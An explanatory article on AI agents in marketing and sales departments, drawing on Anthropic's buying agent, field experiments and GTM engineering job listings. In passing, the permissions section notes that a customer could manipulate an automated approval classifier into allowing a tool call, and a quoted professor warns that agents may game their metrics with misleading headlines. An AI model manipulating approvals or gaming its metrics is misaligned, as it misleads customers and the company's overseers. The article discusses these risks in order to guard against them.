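# AI staff inside business departments, and the skills that marketing and sales jobs will need as agents take over workflows

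## What is an agentic workflow, and how does one run in a sales department?

An agentic workflow is a business process in which AI agents carry out the steps while people set the goals and rules and decide where to review the work. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a customer database, a browser or an email account. In a sales department, an agent might read an enquiry, find out who sent it, answer a question about price and take the order, or pass the conversation to a salesperson if the deal is too large or too unusual.

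Marketing and sales departments have been handing more of this work to agents in 2025 and 2026, and some have hired their own technical people to build and run the agents. Whether every department ends up with its own AI staff, and what its marketers and salespeople will need to know, depends largely on fairly mundane details, such as who writes an agent's instructions and who notices when it gets a price wrong.

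### The jobs concerned

A marketer decides which customers a company tries to reach, with what message and through which channels. The title covers people who plan campaigns, people who write the advertisements, emails and web pages, and people who buy advertising space and study the response. From the sales department's point of view, marketers produce interest, such as a visitor signing up for a webinar or filling in a form to ask for a price.

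The marketing operations specialist manages the email software, forms and mailing lists behind campaigns, and tracks who responded to what. The specialist also manages the rule for when a response counts as a lead, meaning a possible customer worth passing to sales. The work is already software configuration, though usually without much programming.

A sales development representative (SDR), called a business development representative (BDR) at some firms, is usually a junior salesperson who finds possible customers and qualifies them before a senior colleague tries to sell to them. Qualifying a lead means finding out whether there is a real need, a budget and somebody with the authority to buy. John Albert (2026), in *How Anthropic's business development team uses Claude to run inbound and outbound*, describes doing this job at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and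 in earlier jobs. For outbound work, account executives would hand over lists of hundreds of companies, and Albert had to research each one, find the right people and their email addresses, and write to them. Inbound work at Anthropic meant handling the sales inbox, which took about five hours a day, often on the same few questions about the products.

Once a lead looks serious, an account executive takes over and handles the calls, the proposal, the negotiation and the signature. Much of the job happens away from the customer. The trade site SaaStr's *How Anthropic Rebuilt Its Sales Org From Scratch When Demand Went Vertical* (2026) describes how this work went before AI, based on a talk by Eleanor Dorfman, who runs Anthropic's commercial and industries sales team. Preparing for one call took 30 minutes of searching through LinkedIn, old Slack messages and the CRM (customer relationship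 management software, where a company records its customers and sales). Writing a proposal meant having nine tabs of internal guidance on pricing and terms open. Representatives in Europe stayed up late to chase approvals from colleagues on the American West Coast.

Revenue operations specialists maintain the CRM that all these people share. They also write the rules that route new leads to salespeople, define the stages of a sale and produce the figures managers use to forecast. SaaStr lists revenue operations, along with legal, billing and compliance, among the functions that had to grow as fast as Anthropic's sales team. When an agent starts writing to the CRM, it changes the data these specialists maintain.

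### A job is a bundle of tasks

Labour economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which is a useful way to think about these five. A new technology can remove a task, speed one up or create a new one, so the job keeps its title while its mix of work changes.

Albert's job has changed in all of these ways. He still talks to customers, but most of his hours of account research are gone. A scheduled task now works through more than a hundred accounts overnight and leaves a brief, a score and a suggested approach for each one by morning. Answering the inbox is faster because replies arrive as drafts for him to edit. Somebody also now has to maintain the document of common questions and good answers that Claude drafts from, check the CRM changes Claude proposes, and record what was wrong with a bad draft so that the mistake isn't repeated.

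A company may still not keep as many salespeople. Five hours is more than half of a normal working day, and an employer who gets those hours back can use them to serve more customers or to employ fewer salespeople. The choice depends heavily on whether there are customers waiting. Anthropic had far more customers in 2026 than its sales team could serve, which favored keeping its salespeople. A company with flat sales might use the same software to cut staff.

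### Chatbots, fixed automations and agents

Suppose the office manager of a 40-person firm writes to a software company to ask what the team plan costs and whether the firm's data stays private.

A basic chatbot only replies with text. Even if its replies are very good, a manager who wants to buy still has to fill in a form.

A fixed automation follows "if this, then that" rules. If the form gives fewer than 50 employees, the automation creates a record in the CRM, sends the standard email with the price list and alerts the SDR who handles small firms. The rule runs the same way every time, costs almost nothing and is easy to check, because anybody can read it and know what will happen. It also ignores the question about data, because whoever wrote the rule did not think of it.

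An agent reads the message and decides what to do next. It might look up whether the firm already has an account, answer both questions from the company's documents, ask how many of the 40 people would use the product, and open a checkout page for the right number of seats. If the message had come from a hospital, the agent would probably have asked about patient records and reached a different outcome. In both cases, the model picks each step after getting the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence someone wrote in advance.

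Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang make the same distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024). They call a system a "workflow" if its language models and tools follow predefined code paths, and an "agent" if the model directs its own steps and tool use. Agents, they write, are mostly just language models that use tools in a loop, using the result of each action to decide the next, until they meet a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds.

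Their vocabulary causes some confusion, because businesspeople use "workflow" for any process. An agentic workflow in the business sense can contain fixed steps, agents and people. In Albert's inbox system, for example, a timer starts the process every hour, which is a fixed step, and then a model decides which threads need an answer and what the answer should be. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an OECD working paper, examines how existing definitions of AI agents overlap and differ. For someone looking at a product labelled "agent", the practical question is whether the person who set it up chose the steps in advance or the model chooses them as it runs.

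It is often better not to let the model choose the steps. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the simplest thing that works, which for many purposes is a single call to a language model with the right documents attached. If a task splits cleanly into known parts, a predefined path is more predictable. Their examples include writing marketing copy and then translating it, and sorting customer queries into general questions, refunds and technical support so that each kind is handled separately. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), assuming its mistakes are independent and never corrected. Real agents do better than this when they can see that something went wrong and try again. That is easier after a failed search than after confidently quoting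 a customer the wrong price, which produces no error message.

Agents suit tasks where nobody can predict the number or order of the steps. Schluntz and Zhang name customer support as a natural fit because it needs both conversation and action, and because it is clear at the end whether the problem was solved. Handling an incoming sales enquiry is much like this.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic sells a hosting service for agents called Claude Managed Agents. In the service's technical documentation, *Define your agent* describes an agent as a saved configuration that combines a model, a system prompt, tools, connections to outside services and "skills", which are packages of know-how for particular kinds of work.

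The model is the trained AI itself. A company picks one from a list and can swap it for another later. The system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary prose, that tells the agent its role, rules and limits. It stays the same from one conversation to the next.

Tools separate an agent from a chatbot. Each tool is an action that the model can request, such as searching the web, reading a file or fetching a customer's record. The model writes the request in a set format, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Some tools come with the platform. Others are available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services, and a company's programmers can write their own. Schluntz and Zhang advise putting as much care into a tool's description as into the prompt. On one coding agent, they spent more time on the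 tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, so they changed the tool to require absolute ones, and the mistakes stopped. The same approach should work in sales. If the tool for quoting a price accepts only discounts from an approved list, the agent can't use it to give a customer an unapproved 60% discount, even if it misreads the prompt.

The knowledge base holds the facts the agent should rely on, such as the price list, answers to security questions, and the terms for each plan. Without one, a model relies on what it learned in training, which may include last year's prices.

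Permissions determine what an agent can do without asking. Under Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a company can let a tool run immediately or make the session wait until a person approves the call. It can also leave the decision to software run by Anthropic, which checks each call and then runs it, refuses it or refers it to a person. This software treats user messages as a sign of what the company wants, so if the company relays a customer's words as user messages, the customer could get it to allow a call it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic therefore advises requiring approval for any tool that the company would not let that customer run unreviewed. The policies don't cover tools the company has written itself, which in sales may well be the ones that handle money. The company's own code has to control whether those tools run.

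People use tests and logs to find out whether the workflow works. A test can be as simple as a colleague playing an awkward customer, or as elaborate as several hundred stored enquiries with known correct answers, which the team reruns after each change. Logs record what the agent did. According to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the server on Anthropic's platform keeps the history of every session, including the user's messages, tool results and status changes, and a person can redirect or interrupt the agent while it runs. For the ready-made and connected tools, the log also records whether each call went ahead, waited for approval or was refused.

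### Anthropic's agent for incoming sales enquiries

Anthropic uses the same service to sell its own products. Carl Johnson, a sales development leader at Anthropic, described how in a blog post on September 30, 2026, *How Anthropic's sales team rebuilt inbound with Claude Managed Agents*. The post is unusually specific for a company blog, but it is also an advertisement for the platform, and its numbers should be read with that in mind.

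In the old process, somebody who wanted Claude for their company filled in a form, the system routed the lead to a BDR, and the BDR qualified it and passed it to an account executive. Johnson says this works well as long as the team can talk to everyone who is interested. Anthropic's team could not, because the company was getting tens of thousands of requests a month. Some people waited days for answers to simple questions that the public documentation already covered, such as what a plan costs, whether there is a minimum number of seats, and whether Anthropic can meet the contract requirements of HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. If 20,000 requests a month take five minutes each, answering them would take nearly 1,700 hours, or the full-time work of about ten people.

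Anthropic had tried to relieve the pressure before. SaaStr reports that in January 2026 the company opened a self-service route for its enterprise plan, with Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, guiding buyers through it. By the time of Dorfman's talk that spring, 54% of the year's new enterprise customers had come through self-service. Many business customers were evidently willing to buy without meeting a salesperson, which should not be credited entirely to the later agent.

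The new system, which Anthropic calls the buying agent, sits on the contact and pricing pages of the website, inside the product and in emails. The customer starts by explaining what their team would use Claude for. The agent asks some questions, answers the customer's questions about price, data protection and security, and recommends a plan and a number of seats. The customer can then go straight to checkout and buy. If the deal is large or complex, the agent can hand the customer over to a salesperson, who gets the details of the whole conversation, so the customer should not have to start again. The customer can also leave once they have what they came for.

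The 40-person firm from earlier would most likely end up at the checkout. A hospital group would end up with a salesperson if it wanted 2,000 seats and a business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires before an outside company handles patient data.

Johnson says customers choose at the start whether to talk to the agent or a sales representative, but for most of them the choice looks narrower. Many arrive through Anthropic's *Contact sales* web page, which offers a direct purchase by credit card or a chat with Claude. The page says the sales team can only support complex deals, such as deployments of 500 seats or more. The chat can bring in the sales team "when needed", so a small customer who would prefer a person has to go through the agent first.

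### Who built it and who changes it

One engineer built the first version in a few weeks. Johnson attributes the speed to the platform, which handles hosting, tracks sessions and runs the loop of model and tools. That left the prompt, the tools and the knowledge base, which are specific to selling. Anthropic reports similar experiences at other companies. *Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the service, reports that the Japanese internet company Rakuten deployed specialist agents in product, sales, marketing and finance, each within a week.

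"One engineer, a few weeks" is a striking figure and probably an honest one, but it counts only part of the labour. The sales and content staff who worked on the prompt are not in it, and neither are the people who had written the documentation from which the agent answers. The engineer also worked for the company that makes the model and the platform, and could presumably ask either team a question. A manufacturer whose price list lives in a spreadsheet and in the heads of two account executives would have a good deal to do before its engineer could start. (Many companies now give such projects to a go-to-market engineer, a technical employee who builds and automates the systems for finding and winning customers.)

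After the first version, much of the work was writing. Engineering owned the code, while sales and content leads reviewed and edited the system prompt themselves in the platform's web console. A sales lead who sees the agent mishandle a question about seat minimums can rewrite the relevant instruction right away, without filing a ticket with engineering.

They also found that telling the agent its goal, which was to understand what the customer needs, qualify them and recommend the best plan, worked better than setting out every qualification requirement in a flowchart. That fits the distinction between agents and fixed automations, since putting a flowchart in the prompt is an attempt to turn an agent back into a fixed automation. The drawback is that anybcan see from a flowchart what will happen to a given customer, whereas the only way to find out with a goal is to try it.

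So the team worked by trial and error. They first made every change on a staging agent, a copy that customers never see, where anyone at the company could test it. The platform saves each change as a numbered version, so if a change turned out badly, the team could switch new conversations back to an earlier one. They had reached version 7 about a week into internal testing, and they kept changing the prompt every week after launch.

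The version numbers also help when several people edit the same prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, an editor's software can include the number of the version the editor last read when it sends an update, and the platform rejects the update if somebody else has changed the agent since then. If the number is left out and two people change the prompt at once, the later edit silently replaces the earlier one. Programmers have used safeguards like this for decades, but they will be new to most sales leads.

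### The reported results

Anthropic reports that the buying agent holds thousands of conversations a day. Even 2,000 a day would be 60,000 a month, which may be more than the old form ever brought in, so some are probably with people who would not have filled out a form. The customers the agent hands to the sales team become opportunities (deals a salesperson judges real enough to pursue) more than twice as often as leads from the form did, and their deals close about five days faster.

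The first of these comparisons is less impressive than it sounds. Everybody who wanted to talk to Anthropic used to fill in the form, including people with one small question. The agent now answers the people with small questions itself and passes on the rest. If 1,000 people fill in a form and 100 of them become opportunities, the rate is 10%. If an agent answers 600 of those people, who only wanted a quick fact and would never have become opportunities, the sales team gets the other 400. That group includes the same 100 opportunities, so the rate rises to 25% without any extra sales.

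The faster closing is harder to interpret. Part of it may be that customers now get their questions answered before the handover, so the time this takes no longer counts as part of the sale. But the agent hands over the larger and more complicated deals, which normally take longer to close, so the filtering should have made closing slower. The gain could well be real. A proper test would randomly assign incoming customers to the form or the agent and compare total sales per hundred enquiries.

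The improvement in waiting time is clear without such a test. People who used to wait days for a price can now get one in minutes, even at night and in their own language. The change for BDRs is just as clear, since they no longer handle most of the questions that used to fill their days.

### Where the person stands

The salespeople who receive the handovers also have agents, which work under tighter supervision. The inbox system that Albert describes combines a short system prompt, the team's knowledge base and a profile of each representative's writing style. It drafts emails, which a person reads, edits and sends. Another routine compares the stage of each sale in the CRM with the emails and call transcripts. If a customer has started asking about prices, Claude proposes advancing the deal by a stage, gives its evidence and waits for approval. Albert advises other teams to have a person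 check every message before it is sent.

The buying agent does not follow that advice, and at thousands of conversations a day it could not. Customers read its answers before any employee does, so people have to do any checking either beforehand, in the prompt, the permissions and the staging tests, or afterwards, by reading the logs. Someone therefore had to decide which mistakes Anthropic could tolerate. A clumsy explanation of two plans does little harm, but a wrong promise to a hospital about data protection could do a lot, and the company leaves business associate agreements to its human sales team. According to Anthropic's documentation, Managed Agents is not currently eligible for HIPAA coverage, so the agent can discuss HIPAA with a hospital, but the hospital should not paste a patient's record into the chat.

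Most of the decisions in this case did not require an engineer. Programming is the main skill in only one row of the table below, although the agent could not sell anything without it. Matching skills to parts is a matter of judgement, and in a small company one person might handle several parts.

| Part of the case | What somebody has to do | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Line between agent and salesperson | Decide which deals the agent may complete and which it must hand over | Judgement about risk |
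| Knowledge base | Collect the questions customers really ask, with correct answers on price, security and data | Knowledge of customers |
| System prompt | State the goal and the limits so that a newcomer to the company could follow them | Clear writing |
| Model and ready-made tools | Choose the model, switch tools on or off, connect outside services | Configuration |
| Custom tools, such as a link to checkout | Write and maintain the code that carries out the agent's requests | Programming |
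| Permissions | Decide which actions need a person's approval | Judgement about risk |
| Staging tests | Play the customer and spot the answer that would mislead or annoy one | Knowledge of customers |
| Versions | Release a change, and return to an earlier version if it goes badly | Configuration |
| Logs and handed-over conversations | Read what happened and work out what the customer had needed | Knowledge of customers |

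## Which marketing and sales tasks do agents do well?

Agents are good at looking up facts about possible customers, writing first drafts, producing many versions of an advertisement and answering shoppers' questions. It is much less clear whether they are good at strategy or at sales that take months of meetings, partly because both are hard to test.

Marketing and sales work falls roughly into six kinds: research and prospecting (finding companies that might buy, and the right people in them), drafting and producing content, adjusting campaigns while they run, keeping customer data in order, live selling, and strategy.

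### Drafting and producing content

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) paid 2,234 Americans $9 each to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with either another participant or an AI agent, without saying which. Participants had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as possible. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in October 2024. It could do nearly everything a human partner could, including sending messages, rewriting the headline, picking a stock photograph and generating a new image, but only a person could submit an ad.

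People with an agent each submitted 50% more ads than people in all-human pairs. Given the total of 11,024 ads, that is about 5.8 per person, against 3.9. A human pair still made more ads (about 7.7) than one person with an agent. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how many more ads a person makes with an agent than without one. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad before it was submitted, so some of the 50% may come from not having to agree with anybody.

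A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. The text from human-agent teams scored about 0.3 points higher than the text from human pairs, and the images about 0.1 points lower. Ads from human-agent teams were also more alike, especially when people left more of the writing to the agent.

Ju and Aral then published about 2,000 of the ads on X in early 2025. The ads appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. The results are consistent with the human-agent ads getting anywhere from about 6% fewer clicks to about 4% more, which is a fairly narrow margin of error. Cost per click and the time people spent reading the annual report did not differ significantly either.

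Ju and Aral argue that the agent's text did produce a gain, though this average doesn't show it. Ads got about 3.5% more clicks for each additional point in their text rating, and the agent raised that rating by about a third of a point, which comes to roughly 1% more clicks. At the average click rate of 0.14%, that would add about 14 clicks to the 1,400 from a million impressions. This part of the argument is weaker because the researchers randomized the partners and not the quality of the text, and well-written ads may attract clicks for other reasons. If the gain is real, an advertiser could try to keep it by having the agent write the text and a person choose the pictures.

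### Adjusting campaigns

If a model can write fifty versions of an ad cheaply and the advertiser can test them all, the advertiser cares about how good the best one is, not necessarily the average.

In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model rewrote ads written by people. A second model, trained on past campaigns, ranked the new versions, and the first model used the ranking to write another round. The researchers put 50 ads into an adaptive test, which shows the better-performing ads more often as results come in. The top six were all AI-refined, and the best had 45.1% higher engagement than the best ad written by a person. The AI did have human ads to start from. Some of the gain is also probably luck, since the winner among 50 noisy results usually looks better than it is, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why AI-refined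 ads took all six top places.

The ad that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd of the 50, so a marketing team that relied on the model and skipped the test would have run one of the worst ads. The experiment therefore supports using AI to write candidate ads, but not letting it choose the winner unaided. Moving the budget towards the better ad didn't require a language model, since statistical methods for doing so are much older. A language model mostly adds a steady supply of new ads to test.

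### Research, prospecting and data upkeep

For research and prospecting, the evidence is mostly about how much people use AI, and much less about whether it works.

Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that automated sales and outreach work at least doubled its share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. Companies use the API to build Claude into their own software. The work included researching whether business leads were worth pursuing, filling in missing customer data, drafting cold emails (emails to people who have had no contact with the company) and preparing material for salespeople. The growth started from a small base. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic looked for tasks that had at least doubled and appeared at least 300 times, which is a low threshold in a sample on the order of a million conversations.

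Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tried to measure how far such use has gone in each occupation. They call their measure observed exposure, and built it at Anthropic from records of how people use Claude. It starts from a US government list of the tasks in each job. A task counts if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast, alone or with added software, and if enough people already use Claude for it at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes:

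observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)

Suppose a sales development representative spends half the week researching companies, a quarter writing emails and a quarter on the phone. If Claude users automate the research, get help with the emails and don't use Claude for the calls, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0, or 62.5%.

*How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) gives actual exposure scores of 62.8% for sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing (excluding technical and scientific products) and 64.8% for market research analysts and marketing specialists. Both are among the most exposed occupations in the data. Sales occupations as a group score only 26.9%, against a theoretical 62%, but the group includes cashiers and shop assistants. Even so, sales has reached 43% of its theoretical exposure, a larger share than any other group.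 A separate measure by Microsoft researchers, covered by Fortune, also ranks sales jobs high, so the result probably doesn't just reflect who uses Claude.

A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most salespeople still do it by hand, so a score of 62.8% doesn't mean that AI does 62.8% of the work. The score also doesn't measure quality, so a task can score highly even if the results are mediocre.

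Agents of 2025 were not reliable at tasks in a CRM, even though data upkeep sounds like the easiest of the six kinds of work. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites benchmarks in which leading agents completed fewer than 58% of professional CRM tasks that took a single exchange, and about 35% of those that took several. Today's models would very likely do better, but a mistake is still just as harmful, because a wrong entry about a customer's budget stays in the database and goes into next month's forecast.

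### Live selling

The best results for live selling come from online shops. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomized trials of seven uses of generative AI at an online retail firm, including product descriptions, tested on 4.8 million consumers, and titles for Google ads, tested on 1.2 million products. Prices stayed the same throughout. According to Tannenbaum, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, with no rise in returns. The chatbot was compared with no service at all, which is an easy baseline to beat. Anthropic's agent for incoming enquiries had a similarly easy baseline, a form that could take days to get an answer.

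Tannenbaum's own trial is more ambitious. Between May and September 2026, his company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, to its sales agent Javo, or to an agent running on GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. On 20 sites where human staff already answered chats, it assigned some visitors to those staff.

Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The figure covers all site visitors, including those who never opened the chat, so it is the number a shop owner would want. Among visitors who wrote to the agent, Javo converted 21.6% more than the GPT-5.2 version did. Since the two had the same prompt and tools, this suggests that training on sales conversations helps. GPT-5.2 was already some way behind the best models by the end of the trial, so a newer general model might close the gap.

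Javo did about as well as human staff, with 11.26% of the people who chatted with it buying something or becoming a lead, compared with 11.20% for staff. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation. This comparison is less well controlled than the others, because the human staff kept each site's usual chat window while Javo had its own, which greeted visitors after 25 seconds. Different kinds of people may therefore have started conversations in the two groups. The company also sells Javo, so an independent trial would be much stronger evidence. But the cost difference is so big that only a large error would make it unimportant.

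All the agents in the trial told visitors that they were AI. Tannenbaum describes a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when they didn't disclose that they were bots, but disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. People may have got used to AI since then. It probably also matters that visitors to a shop's website choose to start the chat and can easily ignore it.

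Very little of this applies to an account executive negotiating a contract with a hospital group. Sixty of the 100 sites were online shops, 25 sold travel and 15 sold services, and only three of those were business-to-business firms, all in logistics. On the three financial advice sites, the agent could only explain services and book consultations. In Chinese, the strongest of 15 models in a benchmark by Su and colleagues matched junior to intermediate salespeople, but not experts.

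Sales agents also get facts wrong. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a small pilot in which GPT-5-nano, a small model, responded to five invented shopping scenarios, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. It proposed a next step in all five scenarios as a sales representative, compared with two as an assistant, but in each role it chose a clearly suitable product in only three. Some replies made offers the model had no basis for. Five scenarios are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern makes sense because an instruction to push for a sale contains no information about the product.

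A company can guard against some of this. In the 100-site trial, software checked each price, discount and policy statement against the shop's own data before the customer saw it, and returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within limits set in advance. Such a filter catches a wrong price much more easily than a bad recommendation, such as a sofa that won't fit the customer's living room.

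### Strategy, and what workers want to keep

Strategy here means deciding which customers to pursue, what to charge and what the brand should stand for. The evidence on how well agents do this is mostly opinion.

*Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford-led survey by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would like AI to do for them. It also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needs, on a scale from H1 (the agent does everything) through H3 (an equal partnership) to H5 (the agent needs a person continuously involved). The answers cover 844 tasks and date from January to May 2025.

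Workers favored automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. They usually wanted to stay more involved than the experts thought necessary, and the two groups chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. In arts, design and media, which includes writers and graphic designers, workers favored automating just 17.1% of tasks. Several said they would welcome help with organizing or research but not with the creative work itself. This is awkward for marketing departments because Ju and Aral found that the agent was strongest at text. Copywriters who object to automation may well be right about the best work but still see repetitive work, such as product descriptions, automated.

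The tasks that the experts put at H5 tended to need a lot of domain expertise and communication between people. That description seems to fit negotiation and much of strategy, though the experts were judging the agents of early 2025. Anthropic (2026) got similar answers in a later survey, which it linked to data on how about 9,700 people used Claude. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of the situation. Those with at least 15 years' experience were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. They also gave a lower estimate of the share of their tasks that AI could do, by about ten percentage points, than people in their first year.

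Experienced people may know about parts of the job that beginners haven't encountered. They also have more to lose by admitting that a machine could do the job. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Its respondents were regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs. The results are decent evidence of where people currently trust AI, but a rather poor guide to what AI will be able to do in five years.

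### More output without more revenue

Producing more marketing content has become very cheap. In *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* (Daftari, 2026), Leo AI, a startup that cuts long recordings into short clips, says its software sometimes reduces the cost of editing a clip from tens of dollars to under one dollar. Khaled Yafi, who runs the drinks manufacturer The Berry Company, told Daftari that AI had streamlined some of the firm's marketing, but that it was proving difficult to attribute any increase in sales to AI.

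This problem is probably worst in cold email. Suppose a sales team sends 1,000 emails a month and gets 20 replies, a rate of 2%. An agent lets the team send 5,000, but the reply rate falls to 0.5% because the messages are less relevant and other companies have bought similar agents. The team now gets 25 replies. A dashboard that counts emails sent would show a fivefold improvement, even though nearly 4,000 more people have ignored the company. If enough of them mark the emails as spam, mail providers may start to filter its messages to existing customers too.

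These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments above measured replies to cold email. A company can run its own test by sending agent-written emails to a random half of a list and human-written emails to the other half, then counting meetings booked, sales, complaints and unsubscribes. The sameness that Ju and Aral found is a reason to expect problems, because buyers who get many similar emails have little incentive to open another.

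Damage to a brand is harder to measure because it may not appear in that month's sales, but one offensive ad can cost more than its whole campaign earns. Before publishing their sample of ads on X, Ju and Aral removed eight that might have broken the platform's rules on subjects such as violence, sex or drugs. People can make such ads without AI, but an agent that publishes thousands of ads without review would probably let some through.

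### Why measurable tasks advance faster

Advertisers know within a day how many people clicked an ad, and developers can train models on such results. Tannenbaum's company trained Javo partly on 190,000 pairs of sales replies, in which one reply came before progress towards a purchase and the other before the customer stalled or left. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a large randomized trial that compared an ad-writing model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards output that scores well, with one trained by imitation. No one has a comparable dataset showing which brand strategies worked.

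The same difference affects the companies that use agents. Suppose a team wins a quarter of its large deals and wants to know whether an agent raises that to 30%, an excellent result. By the usual statistical standards, the team would need about 1,250 deals with the agent and another 1,250 without. A busy website gets that many shoppers in a morning, but many enterprise sales teams would need years to handle that many deals, and by then they would have changed the model, the prices and many of the staff.

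Simulated customers are a partial solution, but so far not a very good one. On the English part of Su and colleagues' benchmark, models' scores with one simulated customer correlated at only 0.24 with their scores with another. So a developer could greatly improve a sales agent's score on one simulator without making the agent much better at selling.

Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, warned in Daftari's article that an agent can do very well on the metrics it is given while undermining what the company wants. An agent judged on clicks may favor misleading headlines, and one judged on meetings booked will fill the calendar with people who have no budget. Acar adds that much less is known about whether giving AI more autonomy creates commercial value once a company counts the cost of oversight and the effect on long-term customer relationships.

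Agents are also improving quickly at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models.

At that pace, any list of things agents can't do needs to say when it was written. Ju and Aral's agent used the image tools of 2024, so the finding that it was weak with images is probably out of date, and the Stanford experts gave their ratings before the index existed. But even the best agent still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. Those were freelance projects, which come with a written brief from a client who knows what they want, whereas writing the brief is a large part of the job in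 marketing strategy.

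## What technical AI staff are marketing and sales departments hiring?

Marketing and sales departments are mostly hiring builders, who write and maintain the systems that agents run on. Builders are usually called go-to-market (GTM) engineers. A few departments are also hiring coaches, who build tools alongside marketers until the marketers can manage on their own. Coaches seem to be much rarer, but the payments company Stripe has published unusually detailed job descriptions for them.

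### What a GTM engineer builds

Suppose a visitor to a software company's website downloads a report and leaves only a name and a work email address. The GTM engineer's system looks up the visitor's employer and fills in its size and industry, a step known as enrichment. The system then scores how likely the employer is to buy, routes the lead to the salesperson who covers that territory, and has an agent draft a short brief and a first email. Companies did most of this before language models, but somebody often copied data from one program to another.

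Cargo's *What Is a GTM Engineer?* analyzes 1,350 job descriptions from April to July 2026. AI workflows are the most common technical skill, mentioned in 70% of the descriptions. The CRM is mentioned in 57%, enrichment in 50%, systems for outbound email in 46%, routing in 31% and scoring in 28%.

Deciding when not to use AI is also part of the job. Cargo, which sells software for this kind of work, built a system to score how ready each customer was to buy, then moved the calculation into ordinary code and left the agent only the parts that need judgement. A model might give the same company 72 on Monday and 58 on Tuesday, and a salesperson couldn't tell whether anything about the company had changed.

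The more technical jobs look a lot like ordinary software engineering. *Staff GTM Engineer* (2026), a job listing from the password manager company 1Password, asks for at least six years of engineering experience and offers $139,000 to $202,000. The engineer tests AI workflows, releases changes in stages, works with the security team to protect customer data and joins an on-call rota to deal with failures. A week in such a job might include finding out why leads went to a salesperson who had left the company, retesting an email-drafting agent after a change of model, and persuading a sales manager not to automate a task that comes up twice a year.

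Some companies use other titles. Monte Carlo's *AI Marketing Manager* works in the marketing department but builds and monitors agents for lead routing, contract handling and follow-up. Automox's *Go-To-Market Engineer* (2026) also works in marketing, and must write production code in TypeScript and Python and train other teams to use the results. OpenAI wants software engineers for its *Product Engineer, Marketing Innovation* role to build agents that deal directly with customers, where low-code tools aren't good enough.

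Builders more often report to an operations team than to the head of marketing or sales. Cargo could classify the reporting line in only 164 postings, about 12% of the total, so the shares are a rough guide. Of these jobs, 28% reported to revenue operations leaders, 21% to GTM operations leaders, 20% to marketing or growth, and 13% to sales. The rest reported to data teams and founders. Reporting lines are still unsettled, and Deepgram's *Director, GTM Engineering* (2026) places the voice AI company's whole GTM engineering function inside customer success.

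Employers describe the results they want in terms of revenue (68% of postings) and pipeline, meaning deals in progress (59%). Only 2% mention meetings booked, and 2% a sales quota. The revenue figure probably overstates how often companies judge these people by revenue, because Cargo counted words and phrases anywhere in the text, and "revenue operations" is a department name. The low figures for meetings and quotas are more informative, and suggest that employers don't expect the builder to sell.

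Cargo recommends paying a GTM engineer a salary and a company-wide bonus. If an employer adds a bonus for results, Cargo suggests 5% to 15%, measured over six to twelve months because most teams close too few deals in a quarter to measure results reliably. It also advises new hires to spend their first two weeks meeting salespeople, listening to sales calls and checking the CRM for duplicates, and to wait until the second month to build anything. Cargo says the most common way to fail at the job is to build something before understanding how a salesperson spends the day.

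### Stripe's coaches

Stripe calls its coaches Forward Deployed AI Accelerators. Software companies use "forward-deployed" to describe engineers who work alongside a customer, and here the customers are Stripe's own marketers. Stripe has advertised several versions of the job since at least March 2026.

In one version of Stripe's *Forward Deployed AI Accelerator, Marketing* role, each accelerator joins a group of 25 to 45 marketers who share a function, a workflow or a location. The accelerator studies how they work, picks the workflows where AI would help most, and builds agents and other tools for each person's job. If a tool works for one marketer, the accelerator adapts it for the others and documents it for accelerators elsewhere in the department.

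The coaching takes marketers through five stages: awareness of what AI can do, a first success, regular use, changing a whole workflow, and self-sufficiency. Accelerators track each marketer's progress. Stripe wants marketers to eventually design, build and oversee workflows with several agents, which is much of the accelerator's current job.

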